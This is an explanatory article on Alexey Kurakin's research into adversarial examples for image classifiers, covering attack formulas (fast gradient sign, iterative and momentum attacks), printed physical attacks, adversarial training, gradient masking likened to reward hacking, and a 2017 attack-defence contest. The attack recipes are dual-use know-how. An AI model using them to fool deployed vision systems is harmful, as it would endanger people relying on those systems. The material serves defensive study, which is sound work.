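# Alexey Kurakin's research on adversarial examples and adversarial training at scale

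## How adversarial examples are made, and whether they survive a camera

Alexey Kurakin is a machine learning researcher at Google best known for his work on adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, that have been slightly and deliberately changed so that a model gets them wrong. He earned a doctorate at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, joined Google in 2013 as a software engineer on its map products, and moved in 2016 to Google Brain, the company's deep learning group. According to Lessie AI's career profile *Alexey Kurakin*, he has been at Google DeepMind since May 2023 and a senior staff research engineer since May 2025. His publications listed on Google Research's page *Alexey Kurakin* include work on attacks on image classifiers, learning from few labels and, most recently, synthetic text with privacy guarantees.

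An image classifier takes a picture as a grid of numbers and gives a probability to each class on a fixed list. In a colour photograph, every pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. Adding a small, well-chosen amount to each number in a photograph of a washing machine can change the model's answer, even though a person still sees the same washing machine. Random noise does this far less often, even when it is much stronger.

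The perturbation size, epsilon (ε), is the most that any pixel value may change. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure and weights and can compute how each pixel affects its output. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the weights but may still succeed, because an adversarial example made for one model often fools another. This is called transfer, and its success rate depends on the attack and the two models. The attacker can therefore make adversarial examples using their own model and try them on someone else's.

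### Three attacks

*Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) compares attacks that all use the loss J(X, y), which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to class y for image X. The loss is large when that probability is low. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss for the correct class, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. The attacker uses the gradient of J with respect to X to determine, for each pixel value, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.

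The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy had introduced in 2014:

$$X^{adv} = X + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X, y_{true})\big)$$

The sign function keeps only whether each gradient entry is positive or negative, and the formula then moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss for the true class. If the loss were a linear function of the image, no other change within the ε limit could increase it more. Real networks are not linear, so a single large step can overshoot. The attack takes little computation because it needs the gradient only once.

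Kurakin and his co-authors extended it into the basic iterative method, which takes many small steps and computes the gradient afresh at each:

$$X_0^{adv} = X, \qquad X_{N+1}^{adv} = \mathrm{Clip}_{X,\epsilon}\big\{X_N^{adv} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X_N^{adv}, y_{true})\big)\big\}$$

The clipping function keeps each pixel value within ε of its original value and between 0 and 255. The step size α was 1, and the number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. This rule of thumb lets a pixel reach the edge of its permitted range without making the computation too slow.

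If a pixel has a value of 120 and ε = 16, the fast method changes it to 104 or 136 in one step. The basic iterative method changes it by 1 at a time for 20 steps. If the gradient points upward every time, the value reaches 136 after 16 steps, and clipping keeps it there for the last four. If the gradient changes direction, as it may once the other pixels have changed, the value can end anywhere between 104 and 136. For example, 12 steps up and 8 down leave it at 124. The iterative attack therefore often produces a finer pattern, in which many pixels have changed by less than ε.

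Neither method specifies which wrong answer the model should give. That hardly matters for a data set with ten very different classes. But ImageNet, the standard collection of over a million labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes, many of them close neighbours, and an attack that merely makes the right answer less likely may get the model to confuse one breed of sled dog with another. This is a mistake, but not a very interesting one. The iterative least-likely class method was the authors' answer. It first finds the class to which the model gives the lowest probability for the clean image,

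$$y_{LL} = \arg\min_y \, p(y \mid X)$$

and then steps towards it:

$$X_0^{adv} = X, \qquad X_{N+1}^{adv} = \mathrm{Clip}_{X,\epsilon}\big\{X_N^{adv} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X_N^{adv}, y_{LL})\big)\big\}$$

The plus sign becomes a minus because the attacker now wants to lower the loss for the chosen wrong class. For a well-trained model, the least likely class is usually nothing like the true one, so a successful attack makes the model mistake, say, a dog for an aeroplane. The method also doesn't use the true label.

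Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the basic iterative method with a random start. Aleksander Madry and colleagues made it the usual test of a defence from 2017 on. The pixel in the example would start at a random value between 104 and 136 instead of at 120, and an attacker can run the attack several times from different starting points. Other attacks derived from the basic iterative method change the step itself. The momentum attack, for example, carries part of each step's direction into the next.

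On digital images, the iterative attacks were clearly stronger at small perturbation sizes. Kurakin and colleagues tested all three attacks on Inception v3, a Google image classifier, using the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. Even at the smallest ε of 2, the fast method roughly halved top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's first choice is correct. Accuracy then fell little further until ε passed 32, beyond which the noise ruined the images for people too. The basic iterative method did more damage than the fast one up to an ε of about 48, and the least-likely class method made the model misclassify most images even at quite small ε. For their remaining experiments, they kept ε to 16 or less, which people see as slight noise, if they notice it at all.

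### Printing and photographing the images

Earlier adversarial attacks on neural networks assumed that the attacker could feed the altered file directly to the model. A robot or a phone app gets its pictures through a camera, and there was good reason to doubt that a change of a few brightness levels would survive printing, a lens and uneven light. The 2016 experiment tested this with ordinary equipment. The authors printed pairs of clean and adversarial images on an office printer at 600 dots per inch, photographed the sheets by hand with a Nexus 5X phone, and used QR codes in the corners of each sheet to crop and straighten the pictures automatically. They did not carefully control the lighting, angle or distance because they wanted some natural variation, and they did not try to adapt the attacks to the camera.

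The authors tested each combination of attack and perturbation size on two sets of 102 images. They drew one set at random. For the other, the prefiltered set, they kept only images that the model classified correctly before the attack and misclassified with at least 80% confidence after it. This imitates an attacker who checks on a computer which attacks work before printing anything.

To measure the effect of the camera they defined a destruction rate. It counts only the images that the model got right when clean and wrong after the attack, and gives the share of these that the model gets right again once someone has printed and photographed them. A low rate means that the attack survives. At ε = 16 the results were:

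| Attack | Top-1 accuracy on screen, attacked | Top-1 accuracy on photographs, attacked | Top-1 accuracy on photographs, clean | Destruction rate, random images | Destruction rate, prefiltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

The attacks' order of effectiveness reverses when the images are printed and photographed. On the randomly chosen images, the least-likely class method left the model with 1% accuracy on the digital versions, but the model classified 60% of the photographs correctly, 11 points below its accuracy on clean photographs from the same batch. The cruder fast method remained almost as effective after printing.

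Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative attacks rely on subtler patterns, whose effect depends on many pixel values fitting together exactly, and that printing and photography disturb the fit. The fast method changes practically every pixel value by as much as the limit allows, which produces a coarser and stronger pattern. The results for the prefiltered images support this account. With the fast method, these hand-picked, high-confidence attacks survived better than random ones, as one would expect. With both iterative methods they survived worse, apparently because a very confident mistake had required still finer tuning. Perturbation size also matters. At ε = 2, the fast method's destruction rate on random images was 61.1%.

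To study the camera's effects separately, Kurakin and his co-authors also applied simple changes on the computer to 1,000 images at ε = 16. Changing brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative examples and fewer than 20% of the least-likely class ones. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, up to 80% or 90% for the iterative methods. This fits the explanation, because a change of brightness leaves the differences between neighbouring pixels largely intact, while the other three disturb fine detail. None of these changes removed every adversarial example, so JPEG compression alone would be an incomplete defence.

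With about 100 images per condition, 36.4% has a margin of error of nearly ten points either way, and the 12.5% comes from only about fifty images. The gap between 12.5% and 72.2% is far too large to be chance, but smaller differences in the table may be. The measurements also cover only a phone facing the page more or less squarely under indoor light, and an attacker who knew everything about the model. For the black-box case, the authors held printed images up to a phone app running a different classifier, which failed on the adversarial ones, but they did not measure how often such attacks succeed.

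Even so, *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World: A Survey* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which covers more than 100 studies, credits Kurakin and his co-authors with showing that such attacks work in the physical world. Whether they were first is not entirely clear, because Mahmood Sharif and colleagues had already submitted a paper in which printed spectacle frames fooled face recognition, although that paper became public later. Sharif's attack made large changes to a few pixels and was designed to survive printing. The Google experiment showed that faint changes across a whole picture often survive without being designed to.

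### Many viewpoints and real objects

The near-frontal view proved to be the weakest point. Other researchers soon found that standard adversarial examples tend to stop working when the camera moves, and some concluded that real systems were in little danger. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered by building the movement into the attack. Their method, Expectation Over Transformation, looks for one altered image x′ that fools the model on average over a whole distribution T of transformations t, such as rotations, changes of scale and lighting, and camera noise:

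$$\arg\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_{target} \mid t(x')) - \lambda \,\lVert \mathrm{LAB}(t(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(t(x)) \rVert_2 \big]$$

The first term rewards a high probability for the attacker's chosen wrong class. The second penalises visible change, measured in LAB, a colour space where distances roughly match what people see, and λ sets the balance between the two. At every step the algorithm draws a fresh sample of transformations and follows the average gradient. For solid objects, the transformation is the rendering of a digital model. The attacker changes the colours painted on the model, and the algorithm works back from the rendered views to find those changes.

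In simulation, the classifier put flat images in the chosen wrong class in 96.4% of random transformations, and painted objects in 83.4% of random poses. The researchers then had two objects 3D-printed in colour and photographed each 100 times from varied viewpoints. Inception v3 classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and as a turtle in 2. It classified the baseball as an espresso in 59 and correctly in 10. The physical test covered only two objects, and the attack was still white-box. A wider range of viewpoints also requires a larger change to the object or image. According to the survey by Wang, Liu and colleagues, most later physical attacks replaced faint noise with patches that anyone can see but may not find suspicious.

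Researchers still study faint noise on paper, and the largest recent test found the same reversal as in 2016. Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, printed and scanned 144,000 adversarial images of the bubbles that American voters fill in on ballots. Four classifiers labeled each bubble as blank or filled. A self-tuning version of PGD with ε = 16 reduced two of them, VGG-16 and ResNet-20, to 0% accuracy on screen, but both returned to 100% after printing and scanning. A third, CaiT, barely recovered, going from 50% on screen to 54% on paper; a classifier that reads every bubble as filled scores 50%. On paper, the most effective attack against three of the four models limited the total change over the image, not the change to each pixel.

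Some of the recovery may be due to a denoising network that the team applied to every scan. Their data also complicate the explanation from 2016. The attacks whose printed pattern stayed closest to the digital one did not do best, which suggests that survival depends on more than how faithfully the noise prints. Which kind of attack survives seems to depend on the model as well as the printer, so neither success nor failure on screen reliably predicts the result in print.

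Fooling a classifier also does not always fool the machine that relies on it. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, studied commercial driving systems, which commonly remember a sign once they have detected it. An attack must therefore work in frame after frame to hide a sign from such a system, and success rates measured on the model alone can be off by about 50 percentage points. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) tested visible patches, printed as decals, on model vehicles seen from above. It found that much of the apparent success of attacks on object detection in that setting comes from sticking on any object of the same size, so measuring the pattern's contribution requires a control of equal size.

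### People shown the images for a fraction of a second

Kurakin and others at Google Brain designed an experiment on people with the need for such a control in mind. Adversarial examples transfer between networks of very different designs, so Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether they also transfer to people. Because the researchers could not compute gradients through a brain, they ran the targeted iterative attack against ten networks at once and kept only the images that fooled all ten. They also put a layer in front of some of the networks to blur the outer parts of the picture, as the eye does.

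The 38 subjects saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns to cut off further processing. They pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. The perturbation size was 32, twice the maximum in the photo experiment and large enough to notice, but not large enough to change what the picture showed. Subjects saw clean images, adversarial images, and images with the same perturbation turned upside down. The upside-down perturbation has the same strength and texture but no longer lines up with the picture. It changed the answers of two networks held back for testing in at most 1.5% of cases, compared with 57% to 89% for the real attack. If people had done equally badly with both perturbations, spoiled image quality would have explained their errors.

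The subjects did worse on the adversarial images. In the cat and dog sessions, 29 of 35 were less accurate on them than on clean images, and 22 of 35 were less accurate than on the upside-down control. Compared with the control, 16 of 24 were less accurate in the spider and snake sessions, where the pooled result was only just significant, and 23 of 32 in the vegetable sessions. The effect was moderate. In a later analysis of the same 38 people, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) estimated that errors rose by 4 to 9 percentage points over the control.

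Another condition gave better evidence that the perturbation steers people towards a particular class rather than just confusing them. Subjects had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog, when the image showed neither, for instance an aeroplane altered towards "dog" at ε = 40. They picked the attack's target class more often than chance in all three groups. The bias was clear in their quicker answers but not significant in their slowest ones.

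These results do not show that such images fool people who can take their time. The perturbations were meant to leave the picture recognisable to an unhurried viewer. Four of six subjects took one altered spider for a snake in the brief showing, but in a small follow-up survey, none of 13 people did when they could look at length. In slides for a talk that September, Elsayed and colleagues said that the effect "mostly vanishes" with long viewing. In the published NIPS (2018) reviews, one reviewer objected that people generally see the world without a time limit, and suspected that cats and dogs may simply look alike at a glance. The upside-down control partly answers the second point. On the first, Elsayed and colleagues saw two possibilities that their experiment could not separate. Feedback connections in the brain, which need time to act, may make people truly robust, or people may be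 vulnerable to other adversarial examples that attacks on networks without such connections do not produce.

The 2023 study, which Kurakin also co-authored, tested people without a time limit. In the cat and dog task, they still made more errors on adversarial images than on control images (13.5% against 8.9%), but the authors concede that such large perturbations may simply have covered up useful parts of the picture. They therefore ran another experiment with much smaller perturbations. Several hundred people compared two altered copies of the same photograph for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a named class, such as a cat, even though the photograph might show something unrelated, such as an omelette. At ε = 2, they chose the copy altered towards the named class 52% of the time, slightly but reliably more often than chance. A neural network that had not been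 used to make the images chose that copy 85.3% of the time.

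## Adversarial training on ImageNet

Adversarial training is a defence against adversarial examples. At each training step, the algorithm makes new adversarial examples for the model's current weights and trains the model to classify them correctly. Goodfellow and others had tried this on small data sets such as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied it to ImageNet, training Inception v3 on 50 machines.

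Running a 20-step iterative attack on every image would have greatly increased the computation needed for training, so the team used one-step attacks, which compute the gradient once.

### The training algorithm

Each machine reads a batch of 32 images, replaces 16 of them with adversarial versions, and updates the weights on the mixed batch. Kurakin and colleagues found it important for each batch to contain both clean and adversarial images because the network uses batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network using their average and spread over the current batch.

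The perturbation size, ε, varied from image to image. When the team kept ε fixed, the network became robust only to that value. They therefore drew ε at random from the positive half of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8, cut off at 16, so about seven in ten perturbations were smaller than 8.

The loss gives adversarial images less weight than clean ones:

$$\text{Loss} = \frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\Big(\sum_{i \in \text{clean}} L(X_i, y_i) + \lambda \sum_{i \in \text{adv}} L(X_i^{adv}, y_i)\Big)$$

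Here m = 32 is the batch size, k = 16 is the number of adversarial images in the batch, and λ = 0.3 is the weight of each adversarial image relative to a clean one. The adversarial half of the batch therefore carries 23% of the total weight (4.8 of 20.8). Earlier experiments on small data sets had made the whole batch adversarial. On ImageNet, doing so raised accuracy on adversarial images at ε = 16 only from 75.4% to 75.8% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 77.6% to 76.3%.

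For the training attack, the team chose a single step of size ε towards the class the model predicts as least likely. A step towards a random class worked equally well, but most other one-step attacks did worse. Stepping away from the model's predicted class looks almost the same as the fast gradient sign method, but training on it left accuracy under that method at 40.0%, barely above the 36.7% of an ordinary model. Training on the least-likely class step gave 72.2%. Training on random noise didn't help.

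### Strong against one step, weak against many

At ε = 16, the results on ImageNet's validation images were:

| Test images | Top-1 accuracy, ordinary training | Top-1 accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step to the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Basic iterative method | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| Iterative least-likely class method | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The defence removed nearly all the damage from the attack used in training and reduced clean accuracy by less than a percentage point. It also worked against the other one-step attacks that the team tried. It was almost useless against iterative attacks, and the defended network did slightly worse than the ordinary one under the basic iterative method. The team also tried training on iterative examples, but this took a lot of computation, reduced clean accuracy and did not make the network more robust.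 They suggested that much larger models might be necessary. Others later successfully trained ImageNet classifiers on iterative attacks.

Kurakin and his coauthors found some evidence that larger models are more robust. They multiplied the number of filters in every convolutional layer of Inception v3 by factors from 0.5 to 2 and compared accuracy on attacked images with accuracy on clean ones. Among ordinary models, a medium-sized one was the most robust. Among adversarially trained models, robustness kept increasing with size, and the network with twice as many filters did nearly as well on one-step adversarial images as on clean ones. Robustness to iterative attacks also generally increased with size, but no model came close to its accuracy on clean images.

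### Label leaking

When the team used the fast gradient sign method for both training and testing, the network correctly classified 87.0% of attacked images at ε = 16 but only 76.6% of clean ones. This result was suspect because an attack should not make a model more accurate.

Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. The fast method computes its perturbation from the true label, and a single step changes the image in a simple, predictable way. They believed the network had learned to recognise the pattern and infer the label from it. As a control, they trained and tested with the least-likely class step, which never uses the true label. Accuracy was then lower on attacked images (72.0%) than on clean ones (77.3%). The effect also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their patterns vary more. An older MNIST model also showed label leaking, but on only 79 of 10,000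 test images, which was too few for anyone to have noticed.

Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, offered another explanation. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using only the least-likely class step, so training included no perturbations computed from true labels. The network still correctly classified 95.2% of images perturbed by the fast gradient sign method at ε = 16, compared with 92.3% of clean images.

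They attributed this to the shape of the loss. In a smaller network trained the same way, the gradient at the clean image and the gradient a short distance along the attack's path pointed in slightly opposite directions on average. Past that point, stepping further in the original direction lowers the loss again. This account fits the 110-layer network's accuracy, which fell to 86.0% at ε = 2 before rising to 95.2% at ε = 16.

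The experiment shows that a network can display the effect without training on patterns that contain the true label. The label may still matter, because the test attack used it. Under the least-likely class step at ε = 16, the same network scored 90.7%, below its clean accuracy, as in the ImageNet control. Under either explanation, a high score against the fast gradient sign method is weak evidence that a model trained on one-step attacks is robust.

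### Transfer and black-box attackers

A defence that stops only one-step attacks could still be useful if iterative attacks failed to transfer to other networks. To test this, the team made adversarial versions of 1,000 images at ε = 16, kept those that fooled the source model, and counted how many also fooled another. Between two ordinary Inception v3 networks that differed only in random starting weights and the order of training images, the rates were 56% for the fast method, 46% for the basic iterative method and 13% for the iterative least-likely class method. The methods ranked in the same order when tested on whether their adversarial images still worked after printing. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks transfer less often because they overfit to one network's weights.

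Kurakin and his colleagues concluded that adversarial training gives "indirect robustness" against black-box attacks. An attacker without the model's weights would have to use either one-step attacks, which the defence resists, or iterative attacks, which rarely transfer to other models.

The paper's own data already gave some reason to doubt its conclusion. A transfer rate leaves out the images on which the attack failed against the source model. When the attacker altered every image, the second network misclassified 52% under the fast method and 51% under the basic iterative method, compared with about 22% of clean images, so the iterative attack was about as dangerous. The conclusion also assumed that a network that resists one-step attacks computed from its own gradients would resist those computed from another network's.

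### Weak attacks instead of a strong model

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) tested that assumption on the same ImageNet model in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* and found it wrong. An attack normally works best on the network it was made for. But a one-step attack computed on the defended network caused 26.6% error, while the same kind of attack computed on other networks caused 35% to 36%, so a one-step attacker did better without using the defended network's weights.

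The reason lies in what the training rewards. The ideal is to make the loss low everywhere within ε of each image, but one-step training checks only the point that the attack reaches. A network can therefore satisfy the training objective in two very different ways. It can become robust, or it can bend its loss near each image so that the gradient points somewhere harmless. The second solution is what Tramèr and colleagues call a degenerate minimum:

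$$L\big(h(x^{adv}_{\text{one-step}}), y\big) \ll \max_{\lVert x^{adv}-x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(h(x^{adv}), y\big)$$

The left side is the loss of model h on the one-step adversarial image, and the right side is the highest loss for any image within the permitted range. The training loss can be near zero even when other images in that range still fool the model. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist.

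Several measurements show that this had happened. The one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack could find on ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the defended network. The defended network's gradients were larger on average than before (0.17 against 0.10), so shrinking gradients do not explain the drop. Attacks computed on the defended network had also become weaker against other models, causing 36.4% error on ordinary Inception v3, compared with 43.8% for attacks computed on Inception v4. If the network had only learned to resist the attack, perturbations computed from it should still have worked on other models.

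Tramèr and colleagues compare this with reward hacking in reinforcement learning, where a system scores well on its formal objective through behaviour its designer did not intend. The designers wanted a network that withstands strong perturbations, but the objective measured only the loss on perturbations generated using the network itself, so making those perturbations weak also lowered the loss.

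A small change to the attack exposed the problem. Before computing the gradient, the attacker moves each pixel value up or down at random by half of ε, which takes the image out of the region where the loss curves sharply. The attacker then uses the other half of ε for a gradient step. With ε = 16, a pixel at 120 first moves to 112 or 128 and ends at 104, 120 or 136. This attack still needs only one gradient, but it raised the defended network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. On ordinary Inception v3, the error rose much less, from 69.6% to 80.0%. An attack with two gradient steps and no random step caused only 58.3% error on the defended network, so the network's gradient at the clean image was less useful to the attacker than a random step.

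The remedy was ensemble adversarial training, in which each batch's adversarial examples come either from the network being trained or from one of several other networks that are already trained and fixed. Training cannot weaken the attacks from the fixed networks, so the network can lower its loss on those examples only by classifying them correctly.

The team tested ensemble training with attacks transferred from networks that had played no part in the training, and recorded the error under the most damaging of 20 attacks. For Inception v3, this worst black-box error was 51.2% with ordinary training, 40.8% with the 2016 method and 34.0% with ensemble training using two fixed networks. Compared with the 2016 method, ensemble training raised clean error from 22.0% to 23.6% but reduced the additional error caused by the attack from roughly 19 points to 10. Adding a third fixed network lowered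 the worst black-box error only to 33.4%, while error under the network's own one-step attack rose from 30.0% to 43.3% because training now included fewer such attacks. The team concluded that separating the attack from the model matters more than a large variety of attacks. A larger ensemble-trained network, Inception ResNet v2, later served as a baseline defence in a public contest.

In the white-box setting, where the attacker has a copy of the model, iterative attacks and the attack with a random first step did about as much damage after ensemble training as before. The tests did not include attackers who query the model and adapt to its outputs.

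The choice of source network may also matter. On CIFAR-10, Na and colleagues found that iterative attacks transfer well between networks defended in the same way. An ensemble-trained network kept 77.9% accuracy under an iterative attack from an undefended network, but only 55.8% when the attack came from another ensemble-trained network. Tramèr and colleagues had tried one such pair on ImageNet and found no weakness, so it is unclear how far the problem extends to larger images.

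### One-step training since 2020

For some years, most researchers considered one-step training ineffective and trained on PGD, which took several times as much computation. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed that a small change could make one-step training effective. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, plain training with the fast gradient sign method produced a network with 0% accuracy under a strong PGD attack. Starting each training attack from a random point in the permitted range raised accuracy to 44%, and lengthening the step slightly, to 10, raised it to 46%.

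Tramèr's team had already tried training with their own random-step attack on MNIST, but got only 18.0% accuracy under PGD. Wong and colleagues think the kind of randomness explains the difference. Tramèr's version changes each pixel value by 0 or by the full ε. In Wong's version, the starting change can be any value from −8 to 8. An upward step of 10, clipped at 8, then leaves the change between 2 and 8, so the network also trains on intermediate changes. With a step of 16, every pixel ends at the limit, and accuracy under PGD was 0% again.

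Their claim that the method is as effective as PGD training is slightly overstated. With the same engineering shortcuts, PGD training reached 50.7% in 69 minutes, while the one-step method reached 46.1% in 12 minutes, still a large saving in time. On ImageNet, they trained a network in 12 hours on four consumer graphics cards, and it got 43.4% accuracy under PGD at ε = 2. Another network, trained for ε = 4, got 30.2%. These perturbations are much smaller than the 16 that Kurakin's team had aimed for in 2016, and the networks' accuracy on clean images was only 60.9% and 55.5%.

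Wong and colleagues also gave the failure of one-step training a name, catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to about zero during training, while accuracy under the one-step attack stays high. The network may have been robust until then. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, found that one-step and PGD attacks raised the loss by similar amounts early in a CIFAR-10 run, but that PGD raised it far more by the end. One of their remedies penalises the network when its logits (the class scores before conversion to probabilities) differ between the one-step and iterative versions of an image. Kurakin's team reported results for iterative attacks on their ImageNet model only after 140,000 training steps, so we cannot tell from their figures whether it too had been more robust earlier.

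A random start does not reliably solve the problem. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty methods under equal conditions, using AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, the best one-step methods reached about 50% accuracy, matching the best PGD training in a third to a half of the time. But the random-start method averaged 43.1%, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points across three runs. Another method, NuAT, scored 50.1% on CIFAR-10 but only 14.4% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The best PGD training scored 26.9% on CIFAR-100. The largest data set tested was Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, so these results do not establish how well the newer methods work at full scale.

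Some recent explanations of the collapse resemble label leaking. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) build on evidence that one-step perturbations contain label information which the network uses. They found that after a collapse, this information can be transferred from certain images to others, making the network more likely to give those other images the intended label. Their method removes the information during training. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the perturbation to the trigger in a backdoor attack, a planted pattern that makes a model give a particular answer whatever else the picture shows. By contrast, *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that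 the collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, asked why training does not undo the damage. In a CIFAR-10 run with the plain fast gradient sign method, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch (one pass through the training data). A repeat with more frequent checkpoints showed that the sharp fall took only 75 batches, during which clean accuracy rose. Pan then moved the weights gradually from a robust average to their collapsed values. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, while robustness fell by 69% to 77%. Because the loss changes so little, training barely pushes the weights back. The collapsed network matches what Tramèr's team described, with gradients that no longer lead a short attack to the damaging images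 nearby. Under a weak three-step attack, measured robustness rose to 86% while accuracy under the ten-step attack collapsed.

Pan resets the weights to a running average over recent training steps whenever accuracy under PGD drops on held-out images, because the average drifts much more slowly than the weights themselves. The reset was combined with a training method designed for the purpose. Half of that method's CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, but none collapsed with it, and accuracy under AutoAttack reached 50.5%. The reset fails with the plain fast gradient sign method because the weights drift steadily in one direction and the average follows them.

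## How the defences held up when others attacked them

A defence may withstand its designers' own attacks only because those attacks are weak. Kurakin and others at Google Brain therefore organised a contest for NIPS 2017, a leading machine learning conference, in which independent teams attacked one another's defences. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) that such a contest is less conclusive than a mathematical proof but much closer to a real attack than a designer's own test. They also studied the problem because attackers might one day use similar weaknesses to take control of very powerful AI systems, which makes robustness "an important part of the AI safety problem".

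### The 2017 contest

Teams could enter untargeted attacks, which try to make an unknown classifier give any wrong answer; targeted attacks, which try to make it give a particular wrong answer; or defences, which are classifiers meant to resist both. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. The organisers ran the attacks against the defences on 5,000 secret images, collected from outside the public data sets so that nobody could have tuned a program to them. For each batch of 100 images, they chose the maximum perturbation size, ε, at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16, and cut back any change that exceeded it. Each program had 500 seconds per batch, which ruled out the slowest attacks.

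A defence's score was its average accuracy over all attacks. After the contest, the organisers also computed its accuracy under the single most damaging attack:

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[d(a(I_k)) = y_k\big], \qquad \text{worst case} = \frac{1}{N}\min_{a\in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[d(a(I_k)) = y_k\big]$$

Here A is the set of attacks, N is the number of images, and d(a(I_k)) is the answer that defence d gives for image I_k after attack a. Each square bracket counts as 1 if the answer is the correct class y_k and as 0 otherwise. The two measures gave very different pictures:

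| Defence | Final rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy under worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained denoiser | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Random resizing and padding | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Median filter | 4 | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| Random changes to the input | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Ensemble-trained network alone | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

A defence can raise its average score by resisting weak attacks, but a real attacker can use the strongest one available. Judged against the strongest attack, the entry in 24th place was the best in the contest, and it still misclassified nearly half the images. The organisers concluded that practical systems might achieve reasonable robustness against black-box attackers, which looks optimistic given the results in the last column.

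The ensemble-trained network in the bottom row is the Inception ResNet v2 that Tramèr and colleagues had trained partly on adversarial examples from other networks. It had led the first development round with 95.3%, ahead of 69 other entries. The team then released it, so attackers could compute its gradients directly. This probably explains part of the fall to 77.3%, but the final also used different images, and the attacks had improved over three development rounds. High scores in the contest were also partly due to easy images. The network correctly classified 97.9% of the clean images in the first round, compared with 79.8% of ImageNet's ordinary validation images.

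The release also helped the defenders. Most of the leading final entries built on the network, including the one that used random resizing and the one with the best worst-case score, which randomly changed each image before passing it on.

### The winning attack and the winning defence

A team from Tsinghua University won all three tracks. Its attack undermined the reassuring finding from 2016 that iterative attacks rarely transfer to other networks. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, suspected that the basic iterative method follows the gradient into small regions where only the source network makes a mistake. They steadied its direction by keeping a running sum of past gradients:

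$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t, y)\rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

Dividing each gradient by its total size stops a few large ones from dominating the running sum. The factor μ sets how much of that sum carries over to the next step, and the team used μ = 1, which keeps all of it. Suppose the scaled gradients for one pixel value are 3, 2 and −1. The basic iterative method raises the value twice and then lowers it, while the momentum attack raises it all three times because its running sum is 3, then 5, then 4.

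The team computed attacks on Inception v3 at ε = 16 and tried them on Inception v4. The basic iterative method fooled Inception v4 on 22.8% of images, the fast gradient sign method on 28.2% and the momentum attack on 48.8%. With more steps, the basic method gradually became less effective against other networks, while the momentum attack stayed strong.

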